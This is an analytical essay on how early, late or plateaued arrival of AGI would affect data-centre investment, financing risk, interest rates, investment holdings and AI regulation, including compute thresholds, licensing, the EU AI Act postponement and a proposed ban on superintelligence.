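Too much preparation can also do harm, which RAND's report says is easy to overlook because it is spread out and delayed. For example, badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research that never happened. Some people argue that planners should still prepare for early arrival because too little preparation would be much worse than too much. According to the report, this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending.

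Failing the test is not a good reason to reject or postpone a measure either. Forethought points out that work aimed at early arrival often remains useful later, since it builds a research community that can turn to other problems, but that putting off slow work until it is clear that AI will be late sometimes has drawbacks. One of its examples is a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time to build and would matter most if AI came late. Anyone who waited for proof of late arrival would lose many of the years needed to build it.

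## What late arrival does to AI investment

Data centres are another slow project, and by far the most expensive. Companies must start building them a year or two before they know how much AI their customers will buy. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That is a quarter more than the $8.2 trillion Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projected in March in *Financing the AI Buildout*.

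In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh starts with a campus that draws 200 megawatts and costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for the power supply. He then scales the cost up to the 200 gigawatts that US developers could add by 2032 on their present plans. The total therefore depends on those plans, and developers could still cancel many of the projects.

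The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Forecasts for 2026, mostly from the companies themselves, come to about $755 billion, and the paper estimates $1.09 trillion for 2027.

By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, and Anthropic alone had about $65 billion by September. Spending several times that amount isn't necessarily reckless, because a data centre earns money for years and the five companies also use theirs for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Investors need the income to arrive on time, but that doesn't require AGI by a particular date. If sales of useful AI grew fast enough, the data centres would pay for themselves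 even if AGI were fifty years away.

### How much income $1 trillion has to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion, with $600 billion going on chips that last 5 years and $400 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20. These numbers are illustrative, though the split is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's. To recover a sum C over n years with a yearly return of r, the companies need an annual income of

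C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a 10% return, the chips must earn about $158 billion a year and the buildings about $47 billion, for a total of $205 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs.

Income that arrives late has to be larger to give the same return. At a 10% annual return, income that starts five years late must be 1.6 times as large, and income that starts twenty years late must be 6.7 times as large.

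Even these ratios are too optimistic, because they ignore wear. After five idle years the chips are worn out, so the companies must spend another $600 billion before they can earn anything, and the buildings have only 15 years left. To recover everything they have spent in that time, they need about $370 billion a year, or 1.8 times the original amount. After twenty idle years the buildings are worn out too, and nothing bought with the first trillion dollars can still earn income.

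The table shows how the required income changes with the life of the chips and the return investors demand. The last two columns leave out the cost of replacing the chips.

| Return | Income needed if chips last 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | Multiplier if income is 5 years late | 20 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $252 billion | $171 billion | $125 billion | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | $288 billion | $205 billion | $159 billion | 1.6 | 6.7 |
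| 15% | $327 billion | $243 billion | $198 billion | 2.0 | 16.4 |

When income arrives on time, chip life matters most. Cutting it from five years to three adds $83 billion a year at a 10% required return, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only $38 billion. With a long delay, the required return matters far more. Investors demand higher returns when they are nervous, so a delay becomes more expensive to finance as it starts to look likely.

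Most data centres would earn something from today's AI while their owners waited. If those earnings came to $120 billion a year after running costs, they would cover nearly 60% of the $205 billion. If the rest arrived five years late, the companies would then need about $273 billion a year instead of $370 billion.

### What today's AI could pay for

Much of the spending up to 2027 could pay off without AGI. The five companies' capital expenditure for 2025 to 2027 totals about $2.2 trillion. Subtracting the $155 billion a year they spent before the boom leaves roughly $1.76 trillion. On the example's assumptions, that investment must earn about $360 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take a third of revenue, customers must pay about $540 billion a year.

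AI companies' revenue could grow from $100 billion to that level in about 17 months if it increased 3.2-fold a year, as it did for the leading companies in 2024. At 50% a year, which is slow by recent standards, it would take just over four years, and many of the first chips would wear out before revenue caught up. The calculation leaves out other sellers of AI, such as Google, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.

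Van Nieuwerburgh's full $10.3 trillion would be much harder to recover. Recovering it would take about $2.1 trillion a year if all the equipment were in service at once, but the actual figure is lower because the earliest chips will be retired by 2032. Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could raise annual world GDP by 7% implies gains of more than $7 trillion a year, so AI's suppliers would need to capture less than a third of that. On Acemoglu's estimate, AI adds only about $300–500 billion a year to US output, and investors would lose a great deal. Whether investors profit from a plateau could therefore depend on how useful today's AI turns out to be.

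Of all AI spending, training new models depends most on further progress. In an illustration by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train the next model, so its profit is $50 billion. If AI stopped improving, the company could stop training and double its profit.

A company whose model had stopped improving probably couldn't keep its profit for long, because rivals would catch up. The investment strategist David Roche writes in *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that Chinese models often cost only 10–20% as much to use as American ones and reach about 90% of their performance. Companies that need the best model will pay more for it, but most want cheap and reliable help. If AI progress plateaued, customers might get most of the benefit of the buildout and its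 investors very little.

### Why Anthropic did not buy more compute

Amodei expects AI to advance very quickly, but he has said that buying compute a year too early could destroy his company. In December 2025 he called the problem a "real dilemma", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He explained it at length two months later in an interview with Patel.

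Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue, after growing roughly tenfold each year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the start of 2027 and $1 trillion by the start of 2028. To meet that demand, Anthropic would have to order compute one or two years ahead, at $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would be $250 billion at the start of 2028, a quarter of the annual compute bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion.

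Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was mostly unsure about customers rather than the technology. He guessed that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, but thought the trillions in revenue could take another year or two to follow, or even five. Anthropic had therefore ordered enough compute for strong growth, but not for continued tenfold growth each year.

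An AI company's spending is poor evidence of when its leaders expect AGI. Patel objected that someone who really expected such AI should buy as much compute as possible, and that Amodei's caution suited a person who thought it was ten years away. But caution makes sense even on a short timeline, because buying too much compute could lose far more money than buying too little. Suppose a huge order has a 70% chance of earning an extra $200 billion and a 30% chance of destroying a company worth $1 trillion. Its expected value is 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 1,000, a loss of $160 billion.

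So far the more pressing problem has been too little capacity, because demand for AI has grown faster than supply. Tenfold annual growth would have taken Anthropic's revenue to about $46 billion after eight months, but it reached about $65 billion. One good year doesn't make Amodei's reasoning wrong, however, and each further order is larger than the last.

### Who would bear the loss

If demand fell short, shareholders in AI companies would suffer first. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute from cloud companies, which have the credit ratings that lenders want. An AI company that couldn't pay its bill would leave the cloud company with expensive chips that no one was renting. Amazon is especially exposed, since Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of its 2027 spending partly on very large commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic.

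Cloud companies pay for most of the chips themselves, so their own shareholders would bear much of that loss. Lenders carry more of the risk on buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of the building and its power supply. Suppose a $400 million building has $300 million of debt. If its value falls by a quarter, the owner's stake is worthless. If it falls by 40%, to $240 million, the lenders also lose $60 million, a fifth of what they lent.

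Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which raise money from large investors and lend it outside the banking system. Morgan Stanley expects them to supply about $800 billion for data centres between 2025 and 2028. It also expects outside capital of all kinds to cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion cost of the cloud companies' extra compute. Meta, for example, has sold an 80% stake in Hyperion, a data-centre project that will cost about $30 billion.

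Chip makers would keep the money for chips they have already delivered, but they would lose new orders almost at once. Some also own shares in the AI companies that are their customers. If a customer buys chips with money the chip maker invested, the chip maker's sales and the value of its shares would fall together. Roche argues that such circular holdings make it easier to borrow but spread losses to companies that seem unrelated.

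A utility that has built lines and power stations for a data centre still has to pay for them if the data centre closes. Depending on the contract and the regulator, the cost falls on the data centre's owner, the utility's shareholders or, through higher bills, its other customers. A minimum-payment clause protects those customers only while the owner is solvent.

An AI bust could hurt even households that own no AI shares. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, says a bust would reach the wider economy as people with shrinking portfolios spend less and companies stop paying for equipment and construction. If households lost $3 trillion in shares and cut their yearly spending by an illustrative 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $90 billion, or about 0.3% of US GDP.

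Estimates of the second effect vary widely. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, and told Columbia Business School that the country would "basically be in a recession" without data centres. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI accounted for only about a fifth of the 2.2% growth over the year to that quarter. The estimates may differ partly because they measure growth over different periods. Even the lower one implies that a sudden stop would hurt the economy, particularly in places where many builders work on data centres.

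### Debt and share prices in autumn 2026

In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described a shift in AI funding from companies' own cash flow to debt. By November this shift worried the Bank of England, whose *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to others.

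The Bank of England expects the five largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice as much as in 2025 and about two-fifths of their forecast capital expenditure. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Roche's estimates for cloud and AI companies, published in September, total about $3 trillion, half of it promises to buy chips and data centres. Companies may be able to renegotiate some of those promises, which makes them less dangerous than loans of the same size.

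Share prices also fell. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record. Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, then recovered part of it. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

The sell-off is weak evidence that AI progress is slowing. METR published its findings about Anthropic's acceleration on the same day as the 5.5% fall. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and new political obstacles to data centres. All three can get worse while the technology improves.

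AI revenue had also beaten both the superforecasters' estimate and the figure in *AI 2027*, so investors had less reason to panic than the share prices suggest. The Bank found that the market falls had done little damage elsewhere and Britain's financial system had coped. It warned about what could happen if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue while companies still had debts to repay. Fast revenue growth makes that less likely, but it also encourages companies to take on larger commitments.

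### What railways and telecoms left behind

The AI buildout would take up a larger average share of the economy than earlier infrastructure booms did. It stands out less when the yearly shares are added up, because some of those booms lasted much longer. The annual shares for the earlier booms come from Van Nieuwerburgh.

| US buildout | Average share of GDP | Sum of the yearly shares |
|---|---|---|
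| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 62% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 6% |
| AI, 2025–2032, projected | 3.63% | 29% |

On the second measure, spending on AI matches spending on the highways and is less than half of spending on the railways. But the AI spending is concentrated in eight years, so investors have little time to learn whether the early data centres make money before they finance the later ones.

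Railways ruined many of their investors. In 1873 Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had sold bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, failed and set off a financial panic. After another panic in 1893, companies that ran about a quarter of America's track went into receivership. But the track remained, and trains kept running while courts and creditors reorganised the companies. The Northern Pacific reached the west coast in 1883, ten years after the bank failed.

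Telecoms companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s by laying far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the new fibre was idle at the time, but it cost little to keep in the ground, and later owners used it for broadband and video. Engineers also found ways to send more data through the same cable, which made some of the fibre more useful over time.

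About two-thirds of AI spending goes on computing equipment, most of which would be obsolete after a delay that fibre easily survived. Buildings, grid connections and power stations would last, as would trained models and the knowledge of how to make them. On Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, the durable third is about $3.4 trillion. Even that might need expensive changes, because new generations of chips have repeatedly required more power and better cooling.

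A bust could still help users. New owners who bought chips for a fifth of their original price could rent them out cheaply for the chips' few remaining years. Hospitals, universities and small companies could then try uses of AI that had been too expensive, but only soon after the crash.

### How a funding collapse could delay AGI

Late arrival can cause a financial collapse, and a collapse can make arrival later still. The loop works roughly as follows:

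1. AI revenue grows more slowly than investors expected.
2. Lenders demand higher interest, and companies can raise less money by selling shares.
3. Companies order fewer chips and postpone data centres.
4. Researchers have less compute for training and experiments, so models improve more slowly.
5. Customers have less reason to spend more, and revenue disappoints again.

Amodei described part of this loop to Patel. Without revenue, AI companies can't raise money, and without money they can't buy more compute the following year.

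In the earlier example of effective compute, if a slump cut hardware growth from 2.5x a year to 1.2x, each year of the slump would delay AGI by about four months. If companies also laid off researchers and cancelled experiments, cutting algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 1.3x, the delay would be about nine months for each year of the slump, or a little over two years if it lasted three.

A single crash is unlikely to turn early arrival into late arrival unless recovery is slow. Recovery could be slow because chip makers that cancel new factories during a slump can't restore production quickly. The AI winters lasted for years partly because researchers left the field and funders were reluctant to return.

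Several things could stop the loop early. If outside money disappeared and the five big spenders could afford only half of their forecast for 2026, they would still spend about $380 billion, as much as in 2025. Falling chip prices would let surviving companies buy more chips with less money, and governments might pay for data centres for security reasons. The loop also works in the other direction, because faster progress brings in revenue that pays for more compute. This seems to have been the stronger effect in 2026.

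### Interest rates as evidence about timelines

Investors' expectations should also affect the cost of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher if markets expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings.

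The simplest version of the argument is a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the risk that they won't be alive. The term σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

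Because nobody is certain when transformative AI will arrive, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also calculated in an earlier forum post how much various timelines should raise the 30-year real interest rate. Their estimates date from around the end of 2022.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
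| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI was not close or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting that rates would rise.

Rates have risen since then. The 30-year real yield was 2.72% on 11 June 2026 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026). The ten-year real yield rose from 2.36% in mid-July (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026) to the 2.95% reported in December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). A fund of 30-year inflation-linked bonds whose price falls 20% for each one-point rise would have lost about 22% by June, so the bet against bonds would have made money.

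The 30-year rate has risen 1.1 points, exactly what the model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But AI need not be the reason. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) attributes most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February to real rates rather than higher expected inflation. The Bank of England points to energy prices, central bank policy and government debt, and says AI investment may also be raising real rates by increasing the demand for capital. Data centres need loans whether or not they lead to AGI, so that effect is little evidence about timelines. Even if AI explained the whole rise, bond prices would imply a much later date than Kokotajlo's or Ord's.

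There are also good reasons to doubt that the formula would detect an early arrival. Uncertainty makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Chow and colleagues include this in a fuller version:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. With σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 7% adds five points to the safe interest rate, but a standard deviation of 30 percentage points subtracts 4.5. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth averages about 7% but is very risky. Safe rates rise by only about half a point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by roughly three. The lack of a large rise in safe rates is therefore better evidence against confident forecasts of explosive growth than against a wide range of possible arrival dates.

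The effect on interest rates also depends on the type of growth. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI might mainly produce better goods rather than more of the same ones. If money could buy a cure for dementia in 2045, people might save more for that year, and rates would fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and rates, but not the link between extinction risk and rates.

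Unequal gains would also weaken the signal, because people who expected to gain nothing from AI would keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and that 30% growth could hardly benefit only a few. The first reply is weaker if those investors are unsure which of them will gain. Competition for wealth could instead push up interest rates well before any breakthrough, according to Maresca (2025), which models households that try to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives.

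*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. In the paper's economic model, this fall means that the releases made investors expect slower growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both. With so few releases, other news could have contributed to the fall. If the result is right, investors paid attention to AI but found those releases less transformative than they had feared or hoped.

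Markets are a useful check because investors lose money when they are wrong. But market forecasts are less tested on unprecedented events, and few investors gain much from being right about the 2040s. Low interest rates in 2022 also did not predict how far AI would advance by 2026. Bond yields deserve some weight in timeline estimates, particularly as evidence against near-certainty of early arrival, but much less than Chow and colleagues first gave them.

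### Holdings for early arrival, late arrival and a plateau

Even an investor who was sure of when AGI would arrive would face difficult choices. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that AGI would raise the value of assets that complement it and lower the value of those it can replace. But higher interest rates reduce the present value of all future profits. A company that earns $10 a year forever is worth $200 at a rate of 5% and $67 at 15%, so its profits would have to triple for its shares to hold their value.

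| Holding | Early arrival | Late arrival | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies and chip makers | Could gain enormously if owners keep the profits | Today's leaders may fail before the profits arrive | Limited by price competition |
| Companies that use AI | May lose their business to AI | Gain from better tools | Gain from cheaper tools |
| Long-term bonds at fixed rates | Lose value if rates rise | Safer, especially if investment slows | Probably gain as demand for capital falls |
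| Power stations and grids | Scarce and valuable | Useful to many customers | Useful, with local surpluses |
| Cash and short-term bonds | Miss most of the gains | Allow cheap purchases after a crash | Allow cheap purchases after a crash |

When the timeline is very uncertain, a mix of investments makes more sense than the best portfolio for any one scenario. The right mix also depends on what the investor already stands to lose. A translator who would lose their income if transformative AI arrived early has good reason to own some AI shares, which would pay out when wages fell. An engineer at an AI company already risks losing their job in a crash, and owning AI shares would put their savings at risk too.

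States should consider their debts as well as their assets. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond that paid 2.4 percentage points a year less than inflation. If transformative AI pushes real rates up, a state that has borrowed for decades at a fixed rate gains at its lenders' expense. At December's real yields of almost 3%, borrowing for that long is much more expensive insurance, and a state that expects a plateau might do better with shorter loans.

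Early arrival could also shrink the wages that many governments rely on for tax revenue. The United States already has a partial hedge, because a tax on company profits works somewhat like a stake in every profitable AI company under its jurisdiction. Most countries have no leading AI companies to tax. A public fund that held shares in foreign ones would give them some income if AI replaced their workers, but replacing $100 billion a year of lost tax at a 4% return would take a $2.5 trillion fund. Most governments could not afford that, though a smaller fund could offset part of the loss. The fund would also lose money in an AI crash, whereas a government that had spent its savings on a domestic power grid would still have the grid.

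## How the arrival date changes regulation and safety work

Laws take years to prepare and can be out of date by the time they are ready. In 1980 David Collingridge explained why regulation is so hard to time, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily steer a technology while it is new, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say which way. Once the harms are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and argues that the real question about a new technology is when to regulate it rather than whether to.

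If transformative AI arrives early, legislators will have to act on very little evidence. If it takes twenty years or more, they will learn a lot from ordinary use of earlier systems, but by then hospitals, banks and armies may rely on AI, and its makers will have more money to fight new rules. If progress plateaus, regulation is easier because the technology changes slowly enough for the law to catch up.

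### Too late, or aimed at the wrong thing

Legislators can make two opposite mistakes. They can act too late, or they can act early and write rules for the wrong technology.

China made the second mistake in November 2022, when it issued rules requiring providers of "deep synthesis" services to label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* describes the rules as adequate for the generative AI of the time but cites them as a striking example of how fast such rules become obsolete. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, gives an older example. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers.

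AI policy specialists are still unsure what to regulate. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht does not know whether governments should regulate models, the systems built from them, or the laboratories that develop the models, because the answer depends on which technical approach wins.

The harm from each mistake depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose a rule has a 40% chance of addressing the right danger if legislators pass it now, and an 80% chance if they wait four years. If it addresses the right danger, it prevents 100 units of harm when transformative AI arrives. If it doesn't, it causes 5 units of harm a year while it is in force. These numbers are rough and illustrative, and they leave out ordinary harms such as biased hiring software.

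| Approach | AI arrives in 3 years | In 20 years | Plateau for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and never revise | 31 | −20 | −60 |
| Wait four years | 0 | 64 | −16 |
| Act now and revise after four years | 31 | 52 | −28 |

If late arrival and a plateau are equally likely, acting now and revising later is better than waiting when the chance of early arrival is above about 28%, assuming the revision happens. If there is only an even chance that legislators make the revision, early arrival has to be more than 55% likely for acting now to be better.

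Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser rightly centre their argument on revision. They want agencies to gather evidence and adjust rules continuously, and they reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI. They admit this is difficult, because agreement on rules is hard to reach and institutions tend to prefer stability.

### Seven instruments in three scenarios

Some instruments are easier to revise than others, and some do little unless the timing is right.

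| Instrument | Early arrival | Late arrival | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Quick to apply, but don't stop anything | Build up decades of evidence | Cheap, with some needless paperwork |
| Licensing | Strong, if an agency exists in time | May protect today's leaders from competitors | Delays useful products for little extra safety |
| Compute thresholds | Work for a few years | Fail without regular revision | Cover more and more ordinary models |
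| Rules triggered by measured capabilities | Good, if the tests keep up | Good, if agencies keep replacing the tests | Rarely apply, so cost little |
| Expiry dates | Make little difference | Force a review, but useful rules may lapse | Remove rules that nobody needs |
| Temporary pause | Could buy time when it matters most | Probably comes too soon | Achieves little |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Could prevent a disaster | Hard to maintain for decades | Forbids what nobody can build |

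Lawmakers have most often chosen transparency rules so far. California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If transformative AI arrives early, that information will help only when someone already has the power to act on it.

Compute thresholds are a convenient way to decide which models a law covers, since developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in five years developers will need only about 4 × 10²³ operations for what takes 10²⁶ today, and legislators would have to lower the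 threshold by a factor of about 240 to keep covering the same capabilities.

Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 each year. After ten years, the same run would cost about $3.5 million. If algorithms had not improved, the law would then cover universities and medium-sized companies whose models were no more capable than today's. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, which helps.

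Rules triggered by measured capabilities avoid this problem because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. A law could require stronger security for any model that helps novices make a biological weapon. But tests can miss abilities or become too easy, and they usually happen after the model exists.

Licensing is stronger but slower. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold during a six-month review, so by the time a model is licensed, its developer may already have a much better one. A licence required only for release would also miss AI that companies use internally to speed up their own research, which is the main danger in most early-arrival scenarios. In a plateau, the delay does less harm because the model is still current when it is approved, but there are also fewer dangers for the review to find.

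Expiry dates guarantee a review but put good rules at risk. If legislators have a 90% chance of renewing a rule each time it comes up, a rule that expires every five years has a 73% chance of lasting 20 years, and one that expires every two years has a 39% chance. A compulsory review that leaves the rule in force until someone changes it would keep most of the benefit of an expiry date.

### What Europe postponed

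The EU revised its AI Act before much of it applied. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. High-risk systems include those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and AI in products such as medical devices.

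The delays of 12 to 16 months would matter little if transformative AI is twenty years away, although people rejected by faulty hiring software in 2027 will have less protection. The delays wouldn't do much more harm if it arrives early, because rules about hiring software would do little to control AI that automates AI research.

The reason for a revision matters as well as its length. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that commentators attributed the decision to revise the Act to pressure from the Trump administration, and that civil society groups objected. Governments that learn from evidence sometimes have to change their rules, but a change made under pressure from a trading partner doesn't show that a government has learned.

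### A threshold that counts expectations

AI companies set rules for themselves too, and they can tighten or loosen them much faster. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that took effect within ten weeks between April and July.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of ordinary progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

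On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first is about the company's expected progress and the second is about one model.

Counting expectations is a sensible answer to the information half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development. Researchers can measure an acceleration with benchmarks only after they have built the models that benefited from it. If the evidence lags by nine months, for example, a company working at twice its old pace will have made 18 months of progress at the old rate before anyone can confirm the change. Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed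 a past acceleration only afterwards.

Outsiders can't easily check what a company expects, though. METR examined the figures behind Anthropic's August risk report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times, while the public version said only that it was less than 2. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. They disagreed even though METR could see the data. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's public assessment, and Anthropic's filing did not give the size or date of the acceleration it expected.

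Meeting the threshold also doesn't require Anthropic to stop development, but it plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems, and test its models more thoroughly. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them alone. A regulator could use the "observe or expect" wording in a binding rule, but like any trigger, it would need an outside check and an action chosen in advance.

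### Gradual rules on a short timeline

Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, recommended starting with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence legislators need to write binding rules later. Amodei worried that detailed laws passed too early would amount to "safety theater", and laws are hard to undo.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, by Shakeel Hashim, argues that this plan doesn't fit Amodei's own timeline. Amodei thought powerful AI was one or two years away. But SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, passed almost three years after ChatGPT's release. If binding rules took equally long to follow SB 53, they would arrive in mid-2028, several months after Amodei's window ends.

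Hashim's criticism is persuasive against Amodei but less so against gradual rules in general. Someone who shares Ord's broad timeline, with about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, has good reason to collect evidence before writing detailed rules. Meanwhile, legislators could draft a stronger law and have it ready for a vote.

In September, Amodei went further and called on companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers supported him. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that those proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Companies may find it easier to support a slowdown in principle than to support a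 particular law.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

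The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count AI as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that only matches people is closer to what most forecasters call AGI, and a court could decide that the best models of 2026 already qualify. The bill also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This part fits the danger better, but testing for that ability safely is much harder.

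If transformative AI arrives within five years, a law like this could matter more than any other instrument, provided Congress passes it in time and other countries adopt something similar. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. If AI progress plateaus, the ban on superintelligence would impose almost no burden, and most of the burden would come from the pause and the licences. The pause ends only when the new department is running and has clear rules, so a dispute over its budget or leadership could hold back useful AI for years.

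### Deliberate delay

A plateau or a pause could each delay AGI by a decade. In a plateau, nobody knows how to build the next system, while in a pause some developers may know how, or nearly know, and are waiting for permission. Computing power could also accumulate during a pause, as Ord concedes, and at 2.5-fold growth a year there would be about 100 times as much after five years. A government that wants a safe pause therefore has to plan how the pause will end and check for secret projects in the meantime.

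Support for having the option to slow AI down is growing inside AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to do so if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). But no company wants to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concludes from Anthropic's filing that it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants any other measures to apply to the whole industry.

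The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most careful case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately raises life expectancy compared with never launching it as long as

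(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. But the real choice includes waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, another year's wait is worthwhile if

r × P > m × (1 − P)

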